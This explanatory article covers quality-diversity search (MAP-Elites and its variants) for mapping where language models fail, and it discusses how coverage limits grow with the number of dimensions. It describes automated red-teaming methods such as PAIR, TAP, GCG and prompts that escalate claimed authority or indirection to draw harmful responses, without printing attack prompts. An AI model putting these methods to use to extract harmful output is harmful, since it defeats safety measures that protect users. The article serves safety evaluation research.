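# Scaling coverage-based testing of language models to many dimensions and long conversations

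## What does it mean to cover a model's behaviour?

In coverage-based testing of a language model, the tester divides the situations the model may meet into kinds and tries to run at least one test of every kind. The results show where the model failed and how many of the kinds were tested. Passes and failures are hard to interpret without knowing what was tested, since a model may pass every test only because nobody tried the kind of message it handles badly.

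Most testing has aims other than coverage. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and its usual result is an average. A customer-service model that answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly gets the same score whether its five errors are scattered or all concern refunds for angry customers, though a shop would want to know which. Other testers look for the single worst failure, using a search program that repeatedly alters a prompt (the text sent to the model) and keeps the changes that make the response more harmful. This can establish that a severe failure exists, but Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, observe that a search with one goal tends to return many variants of the same successful strategy. They also note that handwritten tests cover only the failures their author thought of.

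A map of failures shows both mild and severe failures and where each occurs. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold of Failure* that such a map is worth making because failures come in regions, where many different prompts lead a model to similar bad responses. The drawback is that the tester must also spend effort on places where nothing goes wrong.

### Descriptors, cells and judges

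A descriptor is a measured property of a test or of the model's response, such as topic, tone or indirectness. Each descriptor is one dimension of the descriptor space, and each test is a point in that space. The tester splits each descriptor into a few ranges or categories, which divides the space into cells. An archive is a table that stores the best test found so far in each cell. In a search for failures, the best test is the one that drew the worst response.

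The judge is the model or person that scores how bad a response is, for instance how harmful. Testers mostly use language models as judges, because a search produces thousands of responses. Munshi and colleagues had two models score each response from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm and kept the highest score. In *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues had the judge compare two responses and pick the less safe one. They give two reasons. Language models agree with people more often when comparing responses than when scoring them, and once a response gets the top score on a fixed scale, the search can no longer identify a worse one.

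Samvelyan and colleagues also measured how often evaluators agree, using 100 pairs of prompts and responses. Humans agreed with each other in 83% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with humans in 81%, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, in 78%. An automatic evaluator can therefore stand in for a person nearly as well as another person can. But evaluators disagree on roughly one verdict in five, so a pattern across many cells is more reliable than the score in any one of them.

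The query budget is the number of calls the tester can make to the tested model. Munshi and colleagues allowed 15,000 queries for a grid of 625 cells, or 24 per cell on average. Samvelyan and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds of search for 100 cells, or 20 rounds per cell on average.

### What the tester knows before the model answers

A tester can measure some descriptors from the prompt alone, such as the length and politeness of a customer's message, though a person or a second model may have to rate the politeness. The tester can measure others only after the model has answered, such as how long the reply is, whether it contains an apology, and which rule it cites. Mouret and Clune (2015) made the same distinction for robots in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. An engineer can measure a robot's height and weight directly, but has to run the robot to learn how much energy it uses.

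With prompt descriptors, the tester can pick an empty cell and write a message to fit it. Samvelyan and colleagues' program first chooses a combination of risk category and style of asking, then has a language model rewrite an existing prompt to match. Choosing the cell first removes the need for a classifier, which might sort prompts wrongly. It also keeps the rewriting model from missing whole categories and lets the program favour cells where the results so far are weak. However, a cell's label records the requested combination, and nobody measures whether the rewritten prompt fits it.

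With response descriptors, the tester can only send a message and see which cell the reply falls into. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quality-Diversity Optimization* that searching for each cell separately is therefore wasteful, because an attempt that misses its intended cell may be what another cell needs.

An empty cell also means different things for the two kinds of descriptor. On a map of prompts, it usually marks a test that nobody has run. On a map of responses, it may mean that no prompt can produce that combination of properties, or that the search failed to find one that does. Mouret and Clune describe the same two possibilities for robots. For example, if a customer-service model has no recorded reply that is both long and rude, it may be incapable of producing one, or testers may not yet have sent the message that provokes it.

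### Filling the grid with MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search looks for many different solutions, each the best of its kind. Its standard algorithm is MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), where an elite is the solution currently stored in a cell of the archive.

Take an invented shop whose language model answers questions about returns. The tester chooses two descriptors of the customer's message, politeness (rude, neutral or polite) and length (short, medium or long), which makes nine cells. The judge compares each reply with the shop's written policy and gives a score from 0, for a correct reply, to 1, for one that is wrong throughout. The algorithm then goes through these steps:

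1. Seed. The tester writes three messages, runs them and puts each in its cell. "Can I return these shoes?" goes into the neutral, short cell with a score of 0.1. A short, rude demand for a refund scores 0.3, and a polite message of medium length scores 0.2.
2. Select. The program picks a filled cell at random, here the neutral, short one, and copies the message in it.
3. Alter. A second language model rewrites the copy, adding that the shoes were a gift, that they are the wrong size and that the receipt is missing.
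4. Run. The program sends the new message to the shop's model, which replies that the customer has 60 days to return the shoes. The policy allows 30.
5. Score. The judge gives this reply 0.7.
6. Place. The program measures the new message, which is still neutral but now long, and looks up the matching cell.
7. Replace. The cell is empty, so the message goes in. If the cell already held a message, the newcomer would take its place only with a higher score.

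The program repeats from the second step until the query budget runs out. In the next round, it might soften the rude demand into a neutral one. If the reply scores 0.4, the new message replaces the original question about shoes, which scored only 0.1. The same loop can search for things other than failures. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses these steps to collect hard but solvable questions that a language model can then train on.

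Messages can move between cells, which helps the search. Samvelyan and colleagues compared their full method with two reduced versions, one that altered each prompt only within its own cell and one that ignored the archive and wrote every prompt afresh. Against Meta's Llama 2-chat 7B, both reduced versions produced a smaller share of prompts that drew unsafe responses than the full method did. Mouret and Clune found similar movement when they traced the ancestry of small neural networks in one of their archives. Most elites had a parent nearby on the map, but their full line of descent often crossed large parts of it.

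### Coverage and QD score by hand

Suppose that after 30 queries the shop's archive holds these scores:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 0.3 | 0.6 | empty |
| Neutral | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Polite | empty | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Coverage is the share of cells that at least one test has reached. Here it is 7/9, or 78%. The QD score is the sum of the quality scores of all filled cells:

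0.3 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 3.3

The highest possible total is 9. An empty cell counts as zero, so the QD score rises both when the search fills a new cell and when it finds a worse reply for a cell it has already filled.

A search can fill every cell of its map and still get a low QD score. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) used the QD score for simulated robots driving through mazes. The easiest maze had 1,024 cells worth up to 1,000 points each, for a maximum of 1,024,000. One run of MAP-Elites filled every cell but scored only about 421,000, because many cells held robots that never got out of a dead end. In model testing, a full map of low scores could mean that the model behaves well everywhere or that the search never found the messages that make it behave badly.

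A QD score alone is just as ambiguous. The shop's 3.3 could also come from three cells at 1.0 and one at 0.3, with more than half the grid empty. In the maps made by Munshi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini has a higher QD score than GPT-OSS-20B (213 against 166) because the search filled about twice as many cells for it. Yet none of GPT-5-Mini's cells scored above 0.5, while 146 of GPT-OSS-20B's did.

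Published coverage figures also differ in what they count. Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that can be filled, while Munshi and colleagues divide by the number of cells in the whole grid. Shihab and Afrin, who tested models that grade the steps of mathematical reasoning, count the cells where they ran a valid test separately from the cells where they found a failure. The shop's tester has visited 78% of the cells and, if the shop counts any score above 0.5 as a failure, has found failures in 33%.

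Neither percentage limits how badly the model might fail in the two empty cells. Shihab and Afrin prove that unless coverage is complete, the share of cells covered cannot by itself limit how bad the worst failure in the uncovered cells could be. Coverage also measures only the properties that the tester chose to track. Shihab and Afrin's own grid sorted tests by five ways of tampering with a solution and five degrees of tampering. They acknowledge that two tests in the same cell could differ widely in meaning, and that a new way of tampering might not belong to any cell.

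### Robots and software

The algorithm comes from evolutionary robotics, where researchers breed robot controllers by altering and selecting them over many generations. They traditionally selected for progress towards a goal, but in a maze this can reward a robot for entering a dead end near the exit. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, dropped the goal and rewarded only novelty, meaning behaviour unlike any the search had already produced. In maze and two-legged walking tasks, their novelty search did significantly better than a search that rewarded progress towards the goal. Later algorithms selected for performance again, but let each solution compete only with others that behaved similarly. MAP-Elites uses a plain grid to group similar solutions.

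One of Mouret and Clune's maps held the fastest simulated soft robot for each combination of body size and share of bone-like material, so it could include a slow, heavy design as well as a quick, light one. In the same experiment, searches for a single best robot filled far fewer cells than MAP-Elites, but they found better designs in the cells they did fill because MAP-Elites had to spread the same number of trials over more cells. Mouret and Clune called their data preliminary, but this explanation applies to any search with a fixed number of queries.

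*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2012), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists familiar measures of software test coverage. Statement coverage is the percentage of a program's statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the percentage of its decisions that come out both true and false during the tests. Both require the source code, and they would reveal little about a language model, because much the same code runs whatever the user writes.

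Combination coverage carries over to language models better, because it depends only on inputs. Kuhn and colleagues picture a program with two inputs of ten values each as a checkerboard of 100 squares. With many inputs, nobody can test every combination, so they measure what share of the smaller combinations, such as pairs of values, a set of tests contains. A covering array is a list of tests built to contain all of these smaller combinations. Kuhn and colleagues developed the measure for spacecraft software with 82 variables and 7,489 existing tests, which engineers had written without combinations in mind. For 82% of the pairs of variables, those tests included every combination of values. On a NIST web page about the measure, Kuhn and colleagues add that an engineer can compute it without running the program, and that tests which follow every path through the code may still leave combinations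 of inputs untried. A tester can likewise count the empty cells in a grid of prompt descriptors before sending the model any messages.

### More descriptors and more turns

Nine cells leave out a lot about the shop's customers, such as what they bought, which language they write in and whether they are telling the truth. Each of these could be a descriptor, but each new descriptor multiplies the number of cells. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, identified this growth as the main weakness of MAP-Elites and noted that researchers had used it with only two to six dimensions.

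Conversations can also run for many turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. Customers with a complaint seldom stop after one. At every turn the customer can send any of the same kinds of message, and the reply may depend on everything that came before. The shop's model might state the 30-day rule correctly at first but abandon it after the fourth complaint, and a grid of single messages has no cell for that failure.

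## Why do current tests cover so few dimensions?

Published quality-diversity maps of language models have two or three descriptors. Most come from red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. The usual two descriptors are the kind of harm requested and the style of the request.

### Maps with two or three descriptors

Samvelyan and colleagues set the pattern in 2024 with a map that crossed ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as slang or role play, to make 100 cells. Their cybersecurity map also had two dimensions, with ten tactics and ten ranges of prompt length. Only their map of trivia questions had three dimensions: topic, question word and length.

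*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) kept the same two descriptors and the 10 × 10 grid but let each cell hold many prompts instead of one. In tests against Ministral-8B, its archive grew to about 10,400 prompts, where the older method keeps 100, but the additional prompts all went into the same 100 cells.

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) crossed 14 risk categories with 11 attack styles to make 154 cells, and filled 97% to 99% of them on three models. The benchmark prompts they started from covered 11% to 13%. A safety classifier assigned the risk category based on both the prompt and the response, so one of the two descriptors depends partly on what the model does.

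Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, used three descriptors: the prompt's strategy, text encoding, and length. Each had six values, which gives 216 cells. The search filled 36 of them and found almost no new ones after about 20 of its 30 rounds.

Testing newer kinds of systems has not led to more descriptors. *T-MAP* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools such as email, but it still sorts prompts by two descriptors, risk category and attack style, on an 8 × 8 grid. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups prompts into "species" by how compatible their texts are. This avoids the problem of counting cells, but it leaves the tester without a list of untried kinds of prompt.

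Tests use so few descriptors partly for practical reasons. Someone has to define the descriptors and their categories by hand, which Dang and colleagues list as a limitation. Each descriptor also adds work to the search. Samvelyan and colleagues' program rewrites every prompt once per descriptor and needs handwritten examples for each attack style. Munshi and colleagues chose two descriptors because two fit on a flat picture, although they expect the real pattern of failures to have more dimensions. Better tools could ease these problems, but the number of cells would still grow too fast as descriptors are added. Munshi and colleagues' map shows that covering even two descriptors takes a lot of work.

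### A map of 625 cells

Munshi and colleagues used two descriptors of the prompt, indirection and authority. Indirection runs from a plain request to a metaphorical or hypothetical one, and authority runs from no claim of status to a claim to be an expert or administrator. GPT-5-Mini rated each prompt from 0 to 1 on both. Splitting each scale into 25 ranges gave 625 cells. The search started from 100 prompts and used 15,000 queries on each of three models. Half of its alterations moved a prompt along one of the two scales, and the rest changed it in other ways, such as paraphrasing it or combining it with another prompt.

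A cell counts as failing if its worst response scores above 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, the search filled 63% of the grid, and 370 of the 394 filled cells were failing. On GPT-OSS-20B, it filled 36%, and 146 of the 227 filled cells were failing. On GPT-5-Mini, it filled 72% and found no failing cells. On all three models, scores changed abruptly at particular levels of authority. Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses almost everywhere except in narrow bands near 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80 on the authority scale.

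Munshi and colleagues gave four other search methods the same number of queries. PAIR has a language model refine a prompt repeatedly, TAP explores a branching tree of such refinements, GCG uses the tested model's internal calculations to adjust the text, and the fourth samples prompts at random. The table shows the share of the grid each method filled and how many failing cells it found.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
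|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 63.0%, 370 failing | 36.3%, 146 failing | 72.3%, 0 failing |
| PAIR | 61.4%, 291 failing | 63.2%, 73 failing | 58.6%, 0 failing |
| TAP | 41.8%, 255 failing | 25.6%, 68 failing | 30.1%, 0 failing |
| GCG | 7.2%, 173 failing | 34.7%, 0 failing | not run |
| Random | 5.3%, 30 failing | 0.8%, 3 failing | 9.0%, 0 failing |

MAP-Elites found the most failing cells on both of the models that failed. But PAIR, though not designed to fill a grid, came within two percentage points of MAP-Elites's coverage on Llama-3-8B and filled far more cells than MAP-Elites on GPT-OSS-20B.

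Chance may also account for some of these gaps. Munshi and colleagues tested five further models with three runs each and 3,000 queries per run. Average coverage ranged from 19% to 28%. For Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the runs agreed closely, with standard deviations below one percentage point. For Llama 4 Maverick, coverage averaged 24% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the number of failing cells averaged 128 with a standard deviation of 84. For a model like that, a single run is a poor predictor of how much of the grid the next run will fill. Munshi and colleagues report no spread across runs for the three main models, so the small gap between MAP-Elites and PAIR on Llama-3-8B could be due to chance.

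### Problems with the map

Both descriptors are properties of the prompt, so the map shows which kinds of prompt the tester tried and how harmful the worst response in each cell was, but it does not sort the responses by kind. The score is the highest of ten harm ratings, so of two neighbouring cells with the same score, one could hold a leak of private data and the other hate speech.

Prompt descriptors also make the coverage figures hard to interpret. The tested model neither writes nor rates the prompts, so random prompts should land in much the same cells whichever model receives them. Yet random sampling filled 33 cells on Llama-3-8B and only 5 on GPT-OSS-20B. A setting that Munshi and colleagues list as a quality threshold of 0.05 for empty cells may explain the difference. If a prompt must score above 0.05 to fill an empty cell, then a cell where the model always behaves well stays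 blank, just like an untested cell. PAIR filled 63% of the grid on GPT-OSS-20B, so prompts for many of its cells exist, even though Munshi and colleagues suggest that the low coverage on that model reflects regions that are hard for the search to fill.

Some of the numbers contradict each other. GCG filled 7.2% of the grid on Llama-3-8B, which is 45 cells, but the table lists 173 failing cells for it. Every failing cell is by definition filled, so at least one figure must be wrong or measure something else. For random sampling on GPT-5-Mini, one table gives coverage of 9.01% and another gives 4.96%, and only the lower figure corresponds to a whole number of cells. A count of how many of the five further models failed in each cell adds up to 489 cells instead of 625. The main MAP-Elites results are more trustworthy than the comparison with other methods, because for each model the number of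 filled cells multiplied by the average score gives the reported QD score.

No method got a score above 0.50 from GPT-5-Mini. Munshi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of strong alignment, with moderate deviation across the whole map, but the scoring formula may also explain it. Each of the two judges gave a verdict of safe or unsafe and a confidence score, and the settings list an equal weighting of votes and average probabilities. If the final score is half vote and half probability, a response that both judges call safe can't score above 0.50, whatever their confidence.

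The average score on this model was 0.47, about what the formula would give if both judges voted "safe" with 94% confidence and the program added that confidence to the harm score. The same ceiling of 0.50 appears for GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, even though the other methods pushed that model to scores near 1. This also suggests that the scoring causes the ceiling. The favorable result for GPT-5-Mini still holds, because a ceiling of this kind means that neither judge ever voted "unsafe". But its QD score of 213 might then come entirely from harmless replies.

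### Each descriptor multiplies the cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of descriptors. With five levels per descriptor, two descriptors give 5 × 5 = 25 cells and ten give 5^10 = 9,765,625. Running 15,000 queries would reach about 0.15% of those, even if every test landed in a different cell.

| Descriptors (5 levels each) | Cells | Most that 15,000 queries can reach | Random tests needed to fill every cell |
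|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100% | 95 |
| 4 | 625 | 100% | 4,400 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 96% | 160,000 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 3.8% | 5.3 million |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.15% | 163 million |

The last column comes from the coupon-collector problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy on average to get every card in a set. Suppose each test is equally likely to land in any of n cells. When k cells are still empty, each test has a k/n chance of hitting one of them, so filling one takes n/k tests on average. Adding these averages for all n cells gives a total of approximately n(ln n + 0.577) tests. For 625 cells, this is about 4,400 tests. The last empty cell alone takes 625 tests on average, because each test has only a 1 in 625 chance of hitting it.

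Real searches fill far fewer cells than the formula predicts, because some cells are much easier to hit than others. Munshi and colleagues used more than three times the 4,400 queries and still left over a quarter of the grid empty on every model. Mitra ran up to 900 prompts per model and filled 17% of 216 cells. If all the cells had been equally likely, 900 prompts would have filled more than 98% of them. A program that chooses an empty cell first and then writes a prompt to fit it can need fewer queries than the formula predicts, but at best it fills one cell per query. At that rate, ten descriptors would still take almost ten million queries.

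Large developers might be able to pay for ten million queries, or even 163 million, but five more descriptors would multiply the number of cells by 3,125, and no plausible budget could cover that kind of growth for long. Munshi and colleagues were already at the limit of their budget, since a third descriptor with 25 levels would have given them 15,625 cells, more than their 15,000 queries.

A tester can fit in more descriptors by giving each one fewer levels. With only two levels each, 13 descriptors make 8,192 cells, which 15,000 queries could in principle fill. But each cell then covers a wide range of messages. If a shop classifies its customers only as polite or rude, a slightly impatient message can share a cell with a threatening one, and a single test would have to represent both. Testers face the same trade-off when they fix the total number of cells in advance. Ten thousand cells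 allow ten levels for each of four descriptors but fewer than two for each of sixteen. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) reports that, on a mathematical benchmark, archives with a fixed number of cells became less informative to the search as dimensions were added.

More descriptors can also make failures harder to find. *AutoQD* (2025), a study of simulated walking robots, points out that if a fixed share of the values on each descriptor is good, the share of cells that are good on all of them shrinks exponentially as descriptors are added. Similarly, if a model failed only when every descriptor had one particular value out of five, one cell in 25 would fail with two descriptors, and about one in 9.8 million would fail with ten.

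A very small grid hardly needs a search algorithm. Shihab and Afrin used a grid of only 25 cells and allowed 45 tests for each piece of reasoning they attacked. Trying every cell in turn found failures in 48% of the cells, while MAP-Elites found them in 40%. Quality-diversity search is therefore most useful on grids that are too large to try exhaustively but small enough to fill within the test budget. With five levels per descriptor, that means at most about five descriptors.

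### What a tester can infer about untested messages

When a tester cannot fill every cell, even high coverage does not ensure that the tested cells reveal enough about the rest. Shihab and Afrin simulated a grid of 576 cells in which they knew the severity of the failure in every cell, on a scale where the worst was 1. After they had found and repaired 96% of the cells, the worst remaining failure still had a severity of 0.62.

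To conclude anything about an untested message, testers have to assume that similar messages get similar scores. They usually make this exact by assuming that the score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two messages. The larger L is, the more sharply the score can change. Under this assumption, Shihab and Afrin prove that if no tested message scores above some value e, and every possible message is within distance r of a tested one, then no possible message scores above e + L × r.

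This guarantee depends on the largest gap between tests, and a few extra tests may not shrink that gap. Shihab and Afrin put estimates from their own 25-cell grid into the formula, with e = 0.02, L = 0.46 and neighbouring cells one unit apart. While any cell was untested, the limit was 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48, higher than the worst failure they had found (0.29). It fell to 0.02 only when they had tested all 25 cells. They present these figures as an illustration, not a guarantee, because several of the inputs are only estimates.

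The same assumption determines how many tests a guarantee requires. Suppose the shop's tester measures each descriptor on a scale from 0 to 1 and defines the distance between two messages as their largest difference on any one descriptor. Suppose also that L is 2 and the tester wants to know the score of every possible message to within 0.1. Each message must then lie within 0.1/2 = 0.05 of a tested one, so neighboring tests can be at most 0.1 apart. That takes 10 tests for one descriptor, 10 × 10 = 100 for two, and 10^10, or ten billion, for ten.

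A tester needs about (L/2m)^d tests to know the score to within a margin m, where d is the number of descriptors and L is the fastest rate at which the score can change. If L doubles, the tests must be twice as close together along every descriptor, which multiplies their number by 4 for two descriptors and by 1,024 for ten. Placing the tests more cleverly can't avoid this if the tester knows only how fast the model's score can change.

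Language models may not be smooth enough even for small maps. Munshi and colleagues describe their maps as smooth surfaces, but they also found abrupt changes at certain levels of authority. On GPT-OSS-20B, a small change in a prompt could turn a harmless response into a harmful one. They estimate L at 6.75 for Llama-3-8B. If that figure applies to their two descriptor scales, knowing every score to within 0.1 would take at least 34 levels per descriptor, or 1,156 tests, nearly twice the number of cells in their grid.

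The assumption can also fail inside a single cell. Two prompts may be equally indirect and claim equal authority but ask for different things, and the model may refuse one and answer the other. Their scores then differ even though their distance on the map is zero, so no value of L fits. Shihab and Afrin therefore require the distance to account for everything that affects the score. This usually means adding descriptors, which increases the number of tests again. Munshi and colleagues, like most testers, also ran their models with some randomness in word choice, so even the same prompt can get a different score when repeated.

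### Combinations that cannot occur

Some cells stay empty because no message can belong to them. A customer cannot name the product, the date of purchase, the fault and the desired remedy in a three-word message. Mitra used a program to build each prompt from templates around the same short request, so the strategy and the encoding partly determine the length. Some of the 180 empty cells may have been impossible to fill.

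Such conflicts become more common as descriptors are added, because each new descriptor can conflict with every existing one. Ten descriptors form 45 pairs, and with five levels each, every pair has 25 combinations of values. If one combination in each pair were impossible, and these were spread at random, a cell would avoid all 45 with probability 0.96^45, or about 16%. Only around 1.6 million of the 9.8 million cells could then hold a message.

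This reduces the work in principle, but the tester seldom knows in advance which cells are impossible, and can rule out only some of them by reasoning, as with the three-word message. A search that stalls at 16% coverage might have filled every possible cell, or it might have missed millions of them.

### Distances become nearly equal

With many descriptors, even the nearest test to a new message is far away. If messages are placed at random in a space where each descriptor runs from 0 to 1, the average straight-line distance between two messages is about 0.5 with two descriptors, 1.3 with ten and 4.1 with a hundred, because every descriptor adds another difference. The standard deviation of the distances stays close to 0.24, so it falls from about half the average distance with two descriptors to only 6% with a hundred. With a hundred descriptors, almost every message is therefore about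 equally far from every other.

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved a general version of this in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* Under broad conditions, the distance to the nearest point approaches the distance to the farthest as dimensions are added, and they found that the effect can appear with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001) showed in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* that adding up the differences on each dimension preserves more contrast between near and far points than straight-line distance does. This slows the loss of contrast but doesn't prevent it.

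If a tester places 15,000 tests at random using two descriptors, the nearest test to a new message is about 0.004 away on average. If the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, using that test's score to predict the new one gives an error of at most about 0.008. With ten descriptors, the nearest test is at least 0.33 away on average, and the prediction could be off by 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1.

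These figures apply when messages are spread evenly and the descriptors are unrelated, which is rarely true of real messages. Beyer and colleagues note that nearest neighbours remain meaningful when the points form tight clusters, or when a few underlying dimensions determine all the others. Customers' messages might well have such a structure. Someone who writes a long complaint usually also gives an order number, mentions earlier contact with the shop and asks for a refund, so these four descriptors may vary almost as one.

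## Can a map of fixed size cover many dimensions?

If customers' messages fill only a small part of the descriptor space, a tester may not need a cell for every combination of values. Vassiliades and colleagues proposed choosing the number of cells first, for example 5,000, and spreading them over the space. The number of cells then doesn't grow as descriptors are added, but each cell has to cover a wider range of messages.

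### Building cells around centres

The method is centroidal Voronoi tessellation, which divides a space into k cells around k centres. Each cell holds all the points that are closer to its centre than to any other centre, and the centre lies at the average position of those points. An exact division is hard to compute in many dimensions, so Vassiliades and colleagues approximate one by clustering sample points. Here is how that works for two descriptors of the shop's messages, politeness and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with only two cells:

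1. Sample. The program draws many points from the descriptor space. Six are enough here: (0.1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.1), (0.3, 0.3), (0.7, 0.8), (0.8, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.9).
2. Start. It picks two random points as centres, say (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3).
3. Assign. Each sample point joins its nearest centre. Two points join the first centre and four join the second.
4. Move. Each centre moves to the average of its points, which gives (0.15, 0.15) and (0.675, 0.675).
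5. Repeat. The point (0.3, 0.3) is now closer to the first centre, so it switches. The centres move to (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), and after that nothing changes.

The program does this once, before the search. MAP-Elites then runs as usual, except that it puts each test in the cell with the nearest centre. A message at (0.4, 0.3) is 0.22 from the first centre and 0.64 from the second, so it goes in the first cell. The distance is calculated from all the descriptors together, so a map with a thousand descriptors needs no more cells than a map with two descriptors.

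### Mazes and six-legged robots

Vassiliades and colleagues tried the method on simulated robots. In the first task, a small neural network steered a robot through a maze and was scored on how close the robot came to a goal. The descriptors were the robot's positions at moments along its path. Each position has two coordinates, so the end point alone gives two descriptors and 500 positions give 1,000. Each run evaluated 200,000 controllers. The table shows the median share of cells filled over 30 runs.

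| Descriptors | Cells in the grid | Grid filled | Fixed map of 5,000 cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,041 | 72% | 73% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9% | 46% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.5% | 40% |
| 50 | too many to store | not run | 38% |
| 250 | too many to store | not run | 36% |
| 1,000 | too many to store | not run | 36% |

The grid's coverage fell mostly because the number of cells grew. With 20 descriptors, 200,000 trials could have filled at most 19% of the grid. Multiplying coverage by the number of cells gives about 5,200 controllers in that grid, compared with 2,000 in the fixed map.

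The grid's controllers were also about as useful as the fixed map's. Vassiliades and colleagues ran the stored controllers in 16 altered mazes, each with a single open route to the goal. With either kind of map and any number of descriptors, the best controller typically came within 10 units of the goal in an arena 1,000 units wide. The fixed map's main advantage in this task was that it could run with 50 or more descriptors, whereas a grid for 50 would have needed 4,096 terabytes of memory just to index its cells.

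The fixed map also gave better results in the second task, which scored a six-legged robot on its walking speed. The map had 10,000 cells. The table gives the median speed of the best robot in metres per second, first with the robot intact and then averaged over six trials, with a different leg removed in each.

| Descriptors | Grid, intact | Fixed map, intact | Grid, leg missing | Fixed map, leg missing |
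|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 24 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 36 | not run | 0.44 | not run | 0.32 |

Each of the six descriptors was the share of time that one leg touched the ground. The larger sets consisted of the controller's settings, which correspond to prompt descriptors.

Vassiliades and colleagues attribute the grid's decline to weak selection pressure, meaning that the search does too little to favour good solutions as parents. A solution stored on a small map has usually outperformed many others, but on a map with millions of cells, most solutions are never compared with another, so the search retains slow robots and keeps breeding from them. The fixed map can have the same problem if it has too many cells. With six descriptors, raising the number of cells from 10,000 to 100,000 made the best robots significantly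 slower.

The same thing would happen in a test of a language model. If 15,000 prompts were spread evenly over the 9.8 million cells of a ten-descriptor grid, only about a dozen would land in a cell that already held one. The search would keep nearly every prompt, however harmless the response. On a map of 1,000 cells, each cell would receive 15 prompts on average, and the search would keep only the one that drew the most harmful response.

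### Larger cells support weaker claims

Suppose 10,000 equal, cube-shaped cells fill a space where each of d descriptors runs from 0 to 1. Each cell has a volume of 1/10,000, so its side is 10,000^(−1/d). A cell therefore spans 1% of every axis with two descriptors, 40% with ten and 83% with fifty. Cells built around centres have other shapes but the same average volume, so these figures give the right scale.

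Coverage of 70% therefore means very different things on the three maps. With two descriptors, it means that for 70% of all possible messages, some test is within 0.01 on both politeness and length. With fifty, one cell can contain both a polite message and a furious one, and testing either one fills the cell.

Even a test in every cell would reveal little about untested messages when there are many descriptors. If the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, where distance is the largest difference on any one descriptor, two messages in the same cell can differ in score by up to 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 with two descriptors. The difference can reach 0.80 with ten descriptors and span the whole scale from 0 to 1 with fifty. A fixed map keeps the search manageable, but it does not reduce the number of tests needed to rule out failures between the tested points.

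A map of fixed size covers many dimensions better if the descriptors vary together. If two underlying properties largely determined ten descriptors, the messages would lie close to a two-dimensional surface inside the ten-dimensional space, and 10,000 cells could divide that surface finely. This works only if the cells' centres lie on the surface.

### Where the centres should go

Vassiliades and colleagues insist that the sample points represent behaviours that can occur. In the maze, a program that picked each position along a path independently would produce paths where the robot jumps across the arena from one moment to the next. No real robot's path would come near most of the centres computed from such samples.

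Vassiliades and colleagues therefore built each sample path under the robot's speed limit of 2 units per step. For example, the program might first place the robot at step 42, within 84 units of the start. It would then choose a position for step 23 that the robot could reach from the start and leave in time to reach its position at step 42. They call this sampling a key factor in reaching 1,000 dimensions. They list the robot's speed and the arena's outer edge as limits, but not the inner walls, so the robot may have been unable to reach some of the cells that stayed empty.

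They advise against the basic method when most combinations of descriptor values are impossible or when nobody knows the range of values in advance. Both are likely for language models, especially with response descriptors. A shop's tester could avoid these problems by taking the sample points from past messages, or from messages written by a language model in many styles.

But a map built from a sample has no cell for a kind of message that the sample lacks. The program puts such a message in the nearest existing cell, where it looks like one more test of a familiar kind. Clustering also tends to place more centres where the sample is dense, so routine questions about delivery would get many small cells, while rare and possibly riskier complaints would share a few large ones.

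### Distortion and Discount Model Search

Even with well-placed centres, the search may never reach most of the cells. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies distortion, where many different solutions land in a small region of the descriptor space. For instance, most rewrites of a customer's message might be fairly polite and of medium length, and very few would be both furious and extremely long. Distortion can occur with two descriptors and gets worse with more.

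They set out to fix a weakness in CMA-MAE, one of the best existing algorithms. CMA-MAE generates a batch of solutions around its current position and then moves in the direction of those that improved the archive most. It measures improvement like this:

improvement = score − discount

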